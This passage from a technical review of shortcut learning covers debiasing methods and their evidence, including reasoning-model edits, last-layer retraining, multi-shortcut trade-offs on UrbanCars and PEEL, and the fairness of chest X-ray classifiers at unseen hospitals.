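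Part of SWEET's average gain seems to come from preventing the model from reasoning for too long. When Fu and colleagues cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens without changing the network's weights, accuracy on the altered problems rose to 62.4%, a gain about three quarters as large as SWEET's. The best method they tried for limiting overlong reasoning reached 62.7%, 2.8 points below SWEET.

Other evidence suggests that the token-level edit does reduce the influence of the irrelevant condition. The edit cut the share of answers that repeated the condition's wording by 77.5%. In 500 comparisons, a language model judged that the edited model devoted less of its reasoning to the condition in 51.6% of cases and more in 4.4%. In most of the rest, the judge's choice changed with the order of the two answers. The sequence-level edit had a much weaker effect on both measures, but it shortened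 the reasoning on original problems too.

The gain transferred to other collections of problems. On altered problems, it was 13.7 points for Math500, which supplied the 20 pairs, and averaged 11.4 points for the other four collections, which range from school word problems to AIME. However, Fu and colleagues tested only maths problems with an irrelevant condition added. They did not test rewording, changed numbers or other subjects, and they describe the method's use on other tasks and perturbations as unverified.

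### Where a shortcut sits in the network

A successful edit does not prove that the shortcut was located where the edit was made. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured the location more directly in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training different parts of a network on different data.

Each image network was divided into six blocks, from the first layer to the last. In the clean version of the data, the spurious feature carried no information about the label, while in the skewed version it nearly always matched the label. Two networks trained side by side on matching batches, one clean and one skewed. The networks shared some blocks, which learned from only one version of the data. The second network's remaining blocks learned from the other version.

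With ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, training the whole network on skewed data raised the error on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Tsoy and Konstantinov split such increases in two ways:

encoding by a block = (error when every block learns from skewed data) − (error when this block learns from clean data and the rest from skewed data)

forgetting by a block = (error when this block learns from skewed data and the rest from clean data) − (error when every block learns from clean data)

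Encoding measures how much a block makes the spurious feature available to the rest of the network, and forgetting measures how much core information the block loses that the other blocks cannot recover.

No single block fully explained either encoding or forgetting. In one set of experiments, the skewed images were watermarked with a handwritten digit that revealed the label. Across four kinds of network, any one block explained at most 76% of the error increase for encoding and 10% for forgetting. The encoding shares of the six blocks often added up to well over 100%, and the forgetting shares to far less, so the blocks do not act independently.

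Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore also added the blocks one at a time, starting from the input. Earlier blocks did most of the encoding, and the final layer did almost none. But when the skew was strong, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, measured as the share of the error increase that disappears if only the final layer learns from clean data. This helps explain why last-layer retraining works so well, and why some of the damage remains afterwards.

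The layers that encoded a shortcut also varied with the shortcut and the network. A small vision transformer encoded the watermark mostly in its second and third blocks but encoded gender in CelebA mostly in its fifth. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that treat layers differently should be adapted to each data set and architecture.

These findings fit pruning across the whole network better than they fit the view that a shortcut is stored in one place. The single-weight edit could still work, because the last layer can stop using a feature that earlier layers still encode. The experiments covered only image classifiers, but SWEET's results also suggest that reliance on a shortcut is spread out. Removing the token-level direction from neurons raised average accuracy on altered problems from 53.7% to 63.5%, and removing it from attention heads instead raised accuracy to 60.6%.

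### The linear-path test

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that even fine-tuning all of a network's weights on clean data can leave its reliance on a shortcut intact. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, many of which had a small box whose position indicated the label, and then fine-tuned the networks on photographs without boxes.

To compare a network before and after fine-tuning, they mixed its two sets of network weights:

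θ(t) = (1 − t) × (weights before) + t × (weights after)

As t goes from 0 to 1, this formula traces a straight path between the two networks. Lubana and colleagues measured loss and accuracy along it. The networks are linearly connected if the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends, and otherwise there is a barrier between them. Reordering a network's hidden units can create a barrier without changing what the network computes, so the researchers also matched the units of the two networks before testing the path.

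They conjecture that two networks with a barrier between them must rely on different features, and they prove a version of this for a simple network with one hidden layer. They also tested each network on photographs with the box removed or moved at random, and on photographs with the box kept but the picture behind it changed, because the conjecture does not rule out linearly connected networks that rely on different features.

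With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually remained linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the two and removed the reliance, but it can destroy much of what the network learned earlier. Fine-tuning worked at any learning rate when the box had perfectly predicted the label in training, because those networks had learned almost nothing else and had to learn the task from scratch.

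The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 photographs without boxes, when 60% of the original training photographs had a box. In the last column, the correct answer is the one the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Method | No box | Box in the usual position | Box in a random position | Usual box, different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
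| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did best on photographs without boxes, so a test on those alone would have missed the problem. The network probably still responded to boxes because the fine-tuning photographs contained none, so training never penalised that response. Last-layer retraining has the same difficulty here, but on Waterbirds its balanced set usually includes birds on misleading backgrounds, so training does penalise the shortcut.

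Lubana and colleagues' method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the new and original networks by raising the loss on photographs with boxes to 1 at random points on the line between their weights. The other brings the average features of each class closer together for photographs with and without boxes. The method therefore needs both kinds of photograph, and they tested it only with artificial cues. It was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 80% of the training photographs had boxes, accuracy was 34.6% without a box and 23.0% with a box in a random position.

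## Removing one shortcut when there are several

Most of the tests so far involve a single known shortcut, but real photographs often contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a data set with two shortcuts. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one often increased its reliance on the other.

### Cars, backgrounds and objects

Each image in their data set, UrbanCars, has a car in the centre and a smaller object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is either urban (an alley or a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road or a field road). The object is also either urban (a fire hydrant or a stop sign) or rural (a cow or a horse). In training, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches the car in 95%. The validation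 and test sets contain every combination equally often.

A shortcut is aligned in an image when it points to the right label and opposed when it points to the wrong one. For each label, *GRIT* (2025) reports 3,610 training images with both shortcuts (background and object) aligned, 190 with only the background opposed, 190 with only the object opposed and 10 with both opposed.

The last of these groups is so small that weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size. If example weights gave all eight groups equal importance, 20 images would carry a quarter of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 289, or 3.6% of the 8,000 images. Balancing only the background would leave 19%. Each further shortcut of this strength multiplies the effective sample size by 0.19.

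Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training mix of groups, then reported how far it differed when the background, the object or both were opposed. They preferred these gaps to worst-group accuracy, which mostly reflects the images with both shortcuts opposed and so can fail to show when a method relies less on one shortcut but more on the other. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. "Discarding" means removing images until the labelled groups are equal in size.

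| Method | Shortcuts labelled in training | Training-mix accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after 1 epoch | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after 2 epochs | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
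| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Discarding | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Discarding | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Discarding | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
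| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Every method given labels for one shortcut narrowed the gap for that shortcut and widened the gap for the other. Using labels for both shortcuts avoided this tradeoff, but discarding images then left only 80 for training, which probably explains why accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%.

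Even so, every method in the table did better than ERM on images with both shortcuts opposed. Group DRO with background labels, for example, raised accuracy on these images from 28.4% to 39.5%, but lowered it from 86.4% to 69.1% on images with only the object opposed.

Just Train Twice traded one shortcut for the other, depending on when its first network stopped training. After one epoch, an ERM network's answers on the balanced validation set agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time, so its errors were mostly on images whose background conflicted with the label. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. These figures explain why errors from a single early network do not flag both shortcuts well, but not why the second epoch favoured the object so strongly.

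The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports two obvious fixes that failed. Stopping the first network after 40 to 60 epochs, the range that suited Waterbirds, left all the gaps close to those of ERM. Adding a second biased network to Learning from Failure, in the hope that each would learn a different shortcut, gave gaps of −15.6, −12.7 and −71.2, slightly worse than ERM's.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, so the network does rely on the watermark. But when they refitted the last layer with Just Train Twice, the loss of accuracy from the watermark grew only from 25.4 to 26.4 points. Training on images with altered textures raised the watermark's effect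 on the carton class from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three of the class's 50 validation images.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, swaps backgrounds and objects between images. It trains one last layer on the original images and one on each kind of altered image. A separate classifier estimates which kind of change a test image shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The gaps on UrbanCars shrank to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9. With the earlier layers frozen, however, the gap with both shortcuts opposed was still −43.3, so most of the improvement came from changing the features.

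### An additive rule

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the trade with a simple linear model. Each input has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these either agrees with the label or does not. Given the label, the features are independent. If a feature agrees with the label with probability ρ in training, its strength is

strength = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

A feature that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.9, and one that is right half the time has a strength of zero. Because the features are independent given the label, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly this sum. For a group of images in which the core feature is intact,

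margin = core strength + (strengths of aligned shortcuts) − (strengths of opposed shortcuts)

The model classifies the group correctly when the margin is positive. Neutralising a shortcut means making it carry no information about the label in training, which removes the shortcut's term from the margin.

Suppose the core feature has a strength of 0.6, the background 1.0 and a watermark 0.8. Features with these strengths predict the label correctly about 65%, 73% and 69% of the time. The table gives each group's margin.

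| Group | Nothing neutralised | Background neutralised | Watermark neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aligned | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Only background opposed | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only watermark opposed | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Both opposed | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

At first, the model correctly classifies images in which only the watermark conflicts with the label, because the core and the background together outweigh the watermark. Neutralising the background removes its support, so this group's margin falls from 0.8 to −0.2 and the model misclassifies these images. The worst group's margin improves from −1.2 to −0.2 but is still negative, so the model now gets two groups wrong instead of one.

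Alavi proves that neutralising another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. It makes the model fail on a particular group exactly when the shortcut is aligned in that group and the group's margin is positive but no greater than the shortcut's strength. Neutralising every shortcut is not always necessary. With a core strength of 0.9, neutralising the background would be enough, because the core alone would outweigh the watermark.

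The UrbanCars results allow a rough check of whether a method has neutralized a shortcut. If the background no longer affects predictions, accuracy should be about the same on images with only the object opposed as on images with both opposed. When Li and colleagues discarded images to balance the backgrounds, accuracy on these two groups was 56.2% and 56.8%. When they balanced the objects instead, accuracy was 32.9% on images with only the background opposed and 30.7% on images with both opposed. Under Group DRO with background labels, accuracy was 69.1% with only the object opposed and 39.5% with both opposed, which suggests that the network still relied partly on the background.

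### Editing images and weighting them

Alavi neutralises shortcuts by editing the training images, for example by giving each bird a random background. The proofs do not cover example weights, but it seems safe to infer that, in the logistic model, weights that make a shortcut independent of the label should have the same effect. As with the dogs and water, the shortcut is then right half the time in the weighted data, so its strength is log 1, or zero, while the other features keep theirs. Weighting away the background would therefore harm the same group as editing it away.

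Alavi shows that the additive rule also holds in the max-margin limit for data in which the core and the remaining shortcuts always match the label. A feature's strength is then the square of its size in the input, however often it agrees with the label. Editing can still neutralise a shortcut in this limit because it creates images with new combinations of features, but example weights cannot because they do not move the max-margin boundary.

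### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

Alavi tested the rule on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs by adding four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch by ERM scored 99.2% on test images with the same mix but 0% on its worst group.

Four shortcuts can each be aligned or opposed, which gives 16 combinations. Neutralising one more shortcut always raised the worst group's average margin. But accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average in groups where the newly neutralised shortcut had been aligned and another active shortcut was opposed. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the direction the rule predicts.

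The rule made one wrong prediction, that neutralising another shortcut would not affect groups whose opposed shortcuts were all already neutral. These groups lost 8.5 points. The rule assumes that the core feature is intact, but the network often failed to recognise the animal itself, and aligned shortcuts had been correcting some of those mistakes.

Alavi then compared debiasing methods on this task, on UrbanCars and on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark that matches the label in 90% of the training images. Alavi's own method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), measures how much each candidate edit changes the network's output compared with irrelevant edits such as cropping. It then checks whether a sample of the influential edits changed the true label, retrains the network on edited images, and repeats the process until no further edit stands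 out. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | Birds with watermark | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 0.2% | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | 34.4% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 43.6% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| PEEL, last layer only | 19.0% | 95.7% | 89.1% |
| PEEL, whole network | 71.3% | 98.2% | 94.1% |

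Group DRO and DFR did worse on their worst groups than random guessing, which would score about 50% on any group of cats and dogs. Alavi attributes this to groups that were nearly empty in training. Among 8,000 images, the expected number with all four shortcuts opposed to the label is 0.05, and the expected number with any particular three opposed is about one, so these groups have few or no images to upweight.

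PEEL could supply them because it had an exact edit for each shortcut. Its lead over the methods with group labels therefore reflects this extra information and does not show that PEEL uses the same data better.

### Birds with a watermark, and UrbanCars again

The same trade-off appeared in the bird photographs with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with only the watermark opposed, and neutralising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with only the background opposed. These losses are much smaller than the gains on the worst group, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with a neutral background, 85.8% with a neutral watermark and 98.2% with both neutral.

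On UrbanCars, Just Train Twice narrowed the background gap from −8.3 to −1.2 but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4. This agrees with the earlier result for errors collected after one epoch. The gap when both shortcuts were opposed still shrank from −61.4 to −16.5, so someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen a large improvement and missed the wider object gap.

When both shortcuts were opposed, DFR had a gap of only −3.6, compared with −45.2 in the earlier UrbanCars experiments, probably because of the data used to refit the last layer. Li and colleagues used a balanced part of the training set with only 10 images per group, while Alavi used the validation set, which has 125 images per group and the same balance as the test set. The better result therefore depends on already having examples of the shift.

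### When a new last layer is enough

PEEL can also freeze the network and retrain only its last layer on the edited images. This reached 95.7% on the birds, close to the 98.2% for retraining the whole network, but only 19.0% on the cats and dogs. Alavi concludes that the cats-and-dogs network, which was trained from scratch, had never learned to represent the animals, while the pretrained bird network already had the features it needed. DFR's score of 43.6% on the cats and dogs is consistent with this, since its classifier was little better than guessing.

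The two experiments also differ in number of shortcuts and task difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining. But the difference in results agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that DFR worked much worse on Waterbirds without ImageNet training.

### Generated edits and bad edits

For most photographs, no exact tool exists for changing one shortcut without changing anything else. Alavi therefore tried a version of PEEL that uses the network's mistakes to look for shortcuts. A vision-language model describes images that the network misclassifies or that are difficult for it, along with images it classifies confidently. Differences between the settings of the two groups become candidate shortcuts, and an image generator makes the edits.

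| Data set | ERM | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | Not available |

Generated edits improved worst-group accuracy on three of these four data sets, but accuracy stayed well below that achieved with exact edits. The generator rarely damaged the bird or car. The main problem was that many edits left the shortcut in place. Only 14% to 43% of accepted test edits changed the true background. None of the editors tested could reliably add or remove the watermark. On CelebA, the edit that changed gender directly failed the check on edits, and two of the three runs kept no edits.

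Edits that change the core feature but keep the old label do more damage, because they act like wrong labels. If a share δ of the edits are bad, a core feature that was right with probability p is now right with probability

p × (1 − δ) + (1 − p) × δ

Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time and one shortcut, right 90% of the time, has not been neutralised. If 5% of edits are bad, the core feature's strength falls from 2.9 to 2.3, just above the shortcut's 2.2. If 6% are bad, it falls below the shortcut's, and the model fails whenever the two disagree. Neutralising more shortcuts lets the model tolerate more bad edits.

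In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately pasted in birds of the wrong kind. When only the background was neutral, such edits at a rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both shortcuts were neutral, the network tolerated more bad edits. In both cases, it tolerated fewer than the rule first predicted. The predictions matched the results only after Alavi adjusted the rule for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

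### Shortcuts that nobody has covered

Alavi tested whether neutralising some shortcuts helps with others by adding four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images, for a total of eight, and neutralising only the first four. On images where only the other four could conflict with the label, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and improved in none. The network had come to rely more on the remaining shortcuts instead of on the animals.

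A test on text was more encouraging. Alavi trained BERT on MultiNLI sentence pairs that a language model had rewritten in 12 ways, such as by changing the style or adding a negation. The test set, HANS, contains pairs whose shared words or structure can wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy on HANS rose from 59.0% to 64.7% with 12,000 further training steps, though a run with 4,000 steps reached only 59.4%. Selecting rewrites based on the model's mistakes gave 62.8%, no better than using all 12. A method that used prior knowledge of the shortcuts in HANS reached 69.8%.

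Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. In the experiment with eight, changing one shortcut altered at most 1.3% of the ERM network's answers, because the other seven together outweighed it. A search based on changed answers therefore found nothing in three of five runs. PEEL's usual test, which measures changes in the size of the output, found all eight in every run, but only because its list of candidate edits already included them.

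## Debiased X-ray classifiers at other hospitals

Images from a hospital that contributed no training data are a harder test for a debiased model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Four of the five authors had also built the *Change is Hard* benchmark.

Neural networks can infer age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray far more accurately than radiologists can. If a disease is more common in one demographic group of training patients, a network can use signs of the group as a shortcut in place of signs of the disease.

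### Six collections of X-rays

The study used six public data sets, which differ widely in their patients and diagnoses. Effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| Data set | Location | Images | Aged 80–100 | With effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | No label |
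| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 5.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 7.5% |

Yang and colleagues trained most of their models on the Boston images and tested them on the other five sets. Each model predicted one of four labels: effusion, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or "No Finding". The demographic attributes were age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race. Only the Boston and Stanford data include race.

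They compared ERM with five other methods. Two of these, ReSample and Group DRO, change how much each group counts in training. DANN and CDANN add a second classifier that predicts the patient's group from the network's features, and train the network to produce features that make this classifier fail. The fifth method averages the network weights over the course of training and ignores groups. They trained 3,456 models in total, using 12 settings and three random seeds for each combination of label, attribute and method.

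The fairness gap measures how much more often a model misses illness in one group than in another. For the three diseases, it is the difference in the false-negative rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the model labels as not having it. If a model missed 30% of enlarged hearts in one age group and 10% in the other, its gap would be 20 percentage points. For "No Finding", it is the difference in the false-positive rate, the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model labels as healthy. The comparisons were between patients aged 80–100 and 18–40, Black and White patients, women and men, and Black women and White men.

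### Smaller gaps on familiar data

On held-out images from the training hospital, ERM's gaps between age groups reached 30 points. The gap for cardiomegaly was about 20 points. Group DRO and DANN could close it with little loss of overall performance, and ReSample narrowed the gaps in some cases.

Overall performance here means the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

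Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced only the final layer of chest X-ray networks with a set of decision trees. This reduced bias at least as much as reweighting and adversarial training of the whole network did, and took a fraction of the computation.

Among Yang and colleagues' "No Finding" models, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to do worse on other clinical measures. Their calibration tended to differ more between groups. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk are ill. The correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Fairer models also had lower average precision and lower F1 scores, two measures that fall when a model raises more false alarms for the same number of correct detections.

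The conflict with calibration arises partly because the disease is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a test detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups. If 30% of the first group are ill, 77% of the patients flagged in that group have the disease. If 10% of the second group are ill, only 47% of those flagged have it. A positive result therefore implies a different risk in each group, even though the error rates are equal.

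### The fairest model at home and elsewhere

Overall performance carried over well to the other hospitals. For every combination of label and attribute, models with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere.

Fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked well. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, and the fairest models in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

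These correlations describe how models rank against each other. A debiased model can fall from the top rank at other hospitals and still have a smaller fairness gap than a model trained with ERM, so the correlations do not show that debiasing usually made models less fair there than ERM did.

To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change in group 1's error rate) − (change in group 2's error rate)

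They applied this to an ERM model that learned to predict "No Finding" from the Stanford images, so a false positive means the model missed an illness. At Stanford, the false-positive rate was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, an insignificant difference. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women (3.0 when calculated from the rounded figures).

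The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the change. It shows which group lost more accuracy, but not whether the scanners, the patients or the labels were responsible. Computing it requires labelled images from the new site. Debiasing on the training data directly targets only the first term. Across a wider set of labels and attributes, Yang and colleagues found that the move affected groups unequally, and that this accounted for a significant part of the new gaps.

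### Choosing models that encode less about the patient

Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the original site, for cases where no data from the new hospital is available. After excluding models whose AUROC fell more than 5% below that of the best ERM model, they compared each rule's choice with that of an oracle, which picks the fairest model using data from the new site. They did this for 42 combinations of external data set, label and attribute.

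Two rules for choosing a model led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Both favoured models whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. To measure that information, Yang and colleagues froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to predict the group from its features, with lower accuracy indicating less information.

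Comparing methods instead of selection rules gave a similar result. Among the models with the smallest home gap from each method, DANN's came closest to the oracle at new sites on average. DANN removes group information from the features rather than reweighting the groups.

The p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they overstate the strength of the evidence. A rank test on 42 settings could not produce a p-value that small, so Yang and colleagues probably ran the tests on the 1,000 resampled averages they drew from those settings. Drawing more resamples would have lowered the p-values further without adding any data.

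Encoding less about the patient's group could plausibly help, because at the original site, models that encoded more also had larger gaps. Yang and colleagues found correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they report. But these correlations don't show that removing the information would close the gap, because a network can encode a patient's age without using it in the diagnosis.

Acting on the features is also more practical when one network predicts many findings at once. Fourteen yes-or-no findings have 16,384 possible combinations, and dividing these by patient group creates even more groups to balance. Yang and colleagues therefore left ReSample and Group DRO out of their experiments with 14 findings.

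Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the training X-rays, which made race and age much harder for a network to recognise. This required no group labels or example weights. The average difference in error rate fell modestly, from 5.5 to 5.2 points between racial groups and from 2.7 to 2.1 points between the sexes, with wide uncertainty. They also tried balancing, adversarial training and several other methods, and none was consistently best.

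Removing demographic information is not always desirable. Yang and colleagues point out that an attribute can be a real cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should then rely on it as much as its true effect warrants. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing the information can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment deletes half of the positive images of women from both the training and test data, so it does not test how a model performs at a new hospital.

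### Reversing the correlation

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested debiased models under a more controlled kind of shift. They used three data sets, each with one known shortcut:

- Handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut is the thickness of the strokes.
- CheXpert X-rays. The task is to detect effusion, and the shortcut is the patient's sex.
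- Scans of the retina. The task is to detect drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut is an artificial filter that imitates noise from the scanner.

The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. Müller and Berens tested each model on the data set's standard test images, on a selection with no correlation between shortcut and label, and on a selection with the correlation reversed. A classifier that used only the patient's sex would have an AUROC of 95% on X-rays with the training correlation, 50% without the correlation and 5% with it reversed.

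Their simplest remedy, rebalancing, samples the rare combinations of label and shortcut more often. The others change the features. In feature disentanglement, the network reduces each image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the shortcut, and training minimises

classification loss + λ × (dependence between the two pairs)

Müller and Berens measured dependence in several ways, including distance correlation and mutual information, which are both zero only when the two variables being compared are independent. StableNet also aims for independent features, but does so by finding weights for the training examples. The table gives the AUROC for the main task.

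| Method | Digits, no correlation | Digits, reversed | X-rays, no correlation | X-rays, reversed | Retina, no correlation | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95% | 88% | 79% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 97% | 88% | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 97% | 96% | 83% | 64% | 97% | 93% |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 97% | 96% | 85% | 72% | 97% | 92% |
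| Distance correlation | 96% | 92% | 79% | 49% | 95% | 88% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 96% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 96% | 97% | 86% | 84% | 98% | 97% |

Rebalancing alone recovered most of the lost performance. On X-rays with the correlation reversed, it raised the AUROC from 46% to 84%. Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, but on these X-rays the combination added only one more point, well within the variation between runs. It helped more on the retinal scans, where it raised the AUROC from 90% to 98% and made the results far more consistent.

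The methods differed more in their features than in their scores. After ERM, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the two diagnosis numbers 85% of the time. Rebalancing lowered this to 67%, and rebalancing with distance correlation lowered it to 54%, close to guessing. If Yang and colleagues' selection rule holds more widely, the combination might do better at a new hospital than expected from its AUROC, but the benchmark does not test this.

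Debiasing also helped less when the shortcut was weaker. On the digits, no method improved much on ERM until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of training images, although several methods helped on the X-rays at 70–85%. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Almost all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals, so models learned to recognise the source.

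Testing a classifier on a reversed correlation is different from testing it at a new hospital. The scanners and labelling rules stay the same, and every kind of image in the reversed test set also occurs in training, so importance weights exist. Women with effusion and men without it make up 5% of the X-ray training set and 95% of the reversed test set, so their weight is 19. The other two combinations have a weight of 1/19. These weights would cut the effective sample size to about 5.5% of the training images.

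At a new hospital, the link between sex and effusion may hardly change, while much else does. The reversed test is therefore harder than a new hospital for models that use sex to predict effusion, but easier in every other respect.

Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on text, keeping the sources the same and reversing only their link to the label. Across three data sets, two of them clinical, worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both ERM and group DRO, 64% when they sampled rare combinations of source and label more often, and 65% when they discarded examples from the common combinations.

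### Tumour slides from an unseen hospital

An older benchmark, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), shows how well weighting works at a hospital absent from the training data. It collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice. One of them, Camelyon17, contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital.

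ERM was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the unseen one. Some of this drop could be because the slides at the test hospital were harder to classify. Group DRO, with the three training hospitals as its groups, was 68.4% accurate at the unseen hospital. Accuracy varied by six or seven points between runs, so the two methods did about equally well there.

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0% on CivilComments, the one WILDS data set in which only the proportions of the groups change. On the other nine data sets, including Camelyon17, it scored below ERM.

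Koh and colleagues describe all the data as a mixture of domains, which here are hospitals. Importance weights can correct for a change in the hospitals' proportions, as they can for the Waterbirds groups, but a hospital missing from training has no examples to weight.

Group DRO has the same limit, because it prepares the network only for mixtures of the three training hospitals. Slides like these probably differ between hospitals mainly in their staining, which uses dyes to make tissue visible under a microscope. Giving one training hospital more weight cannot add a stain that is missing from all three.

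More varied training images can help with this, and later methods have done much better. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a list of published results, gives 92.1% for ERM with targeted augmentation, which alters training images to imitate differences between hospitals. The list's highest score is 95.4%, from a vision transformer that learned its features without labels.

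Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their X-ray data sets in the images and in how common each disease was, both overall and within most patient groups. They also rebalanced a test set so that each combination of age and race was equally common and had the same rate of disease. This reduced some fairness gaps, but significant gaps remained, so unequal disease rates were not the only cause.

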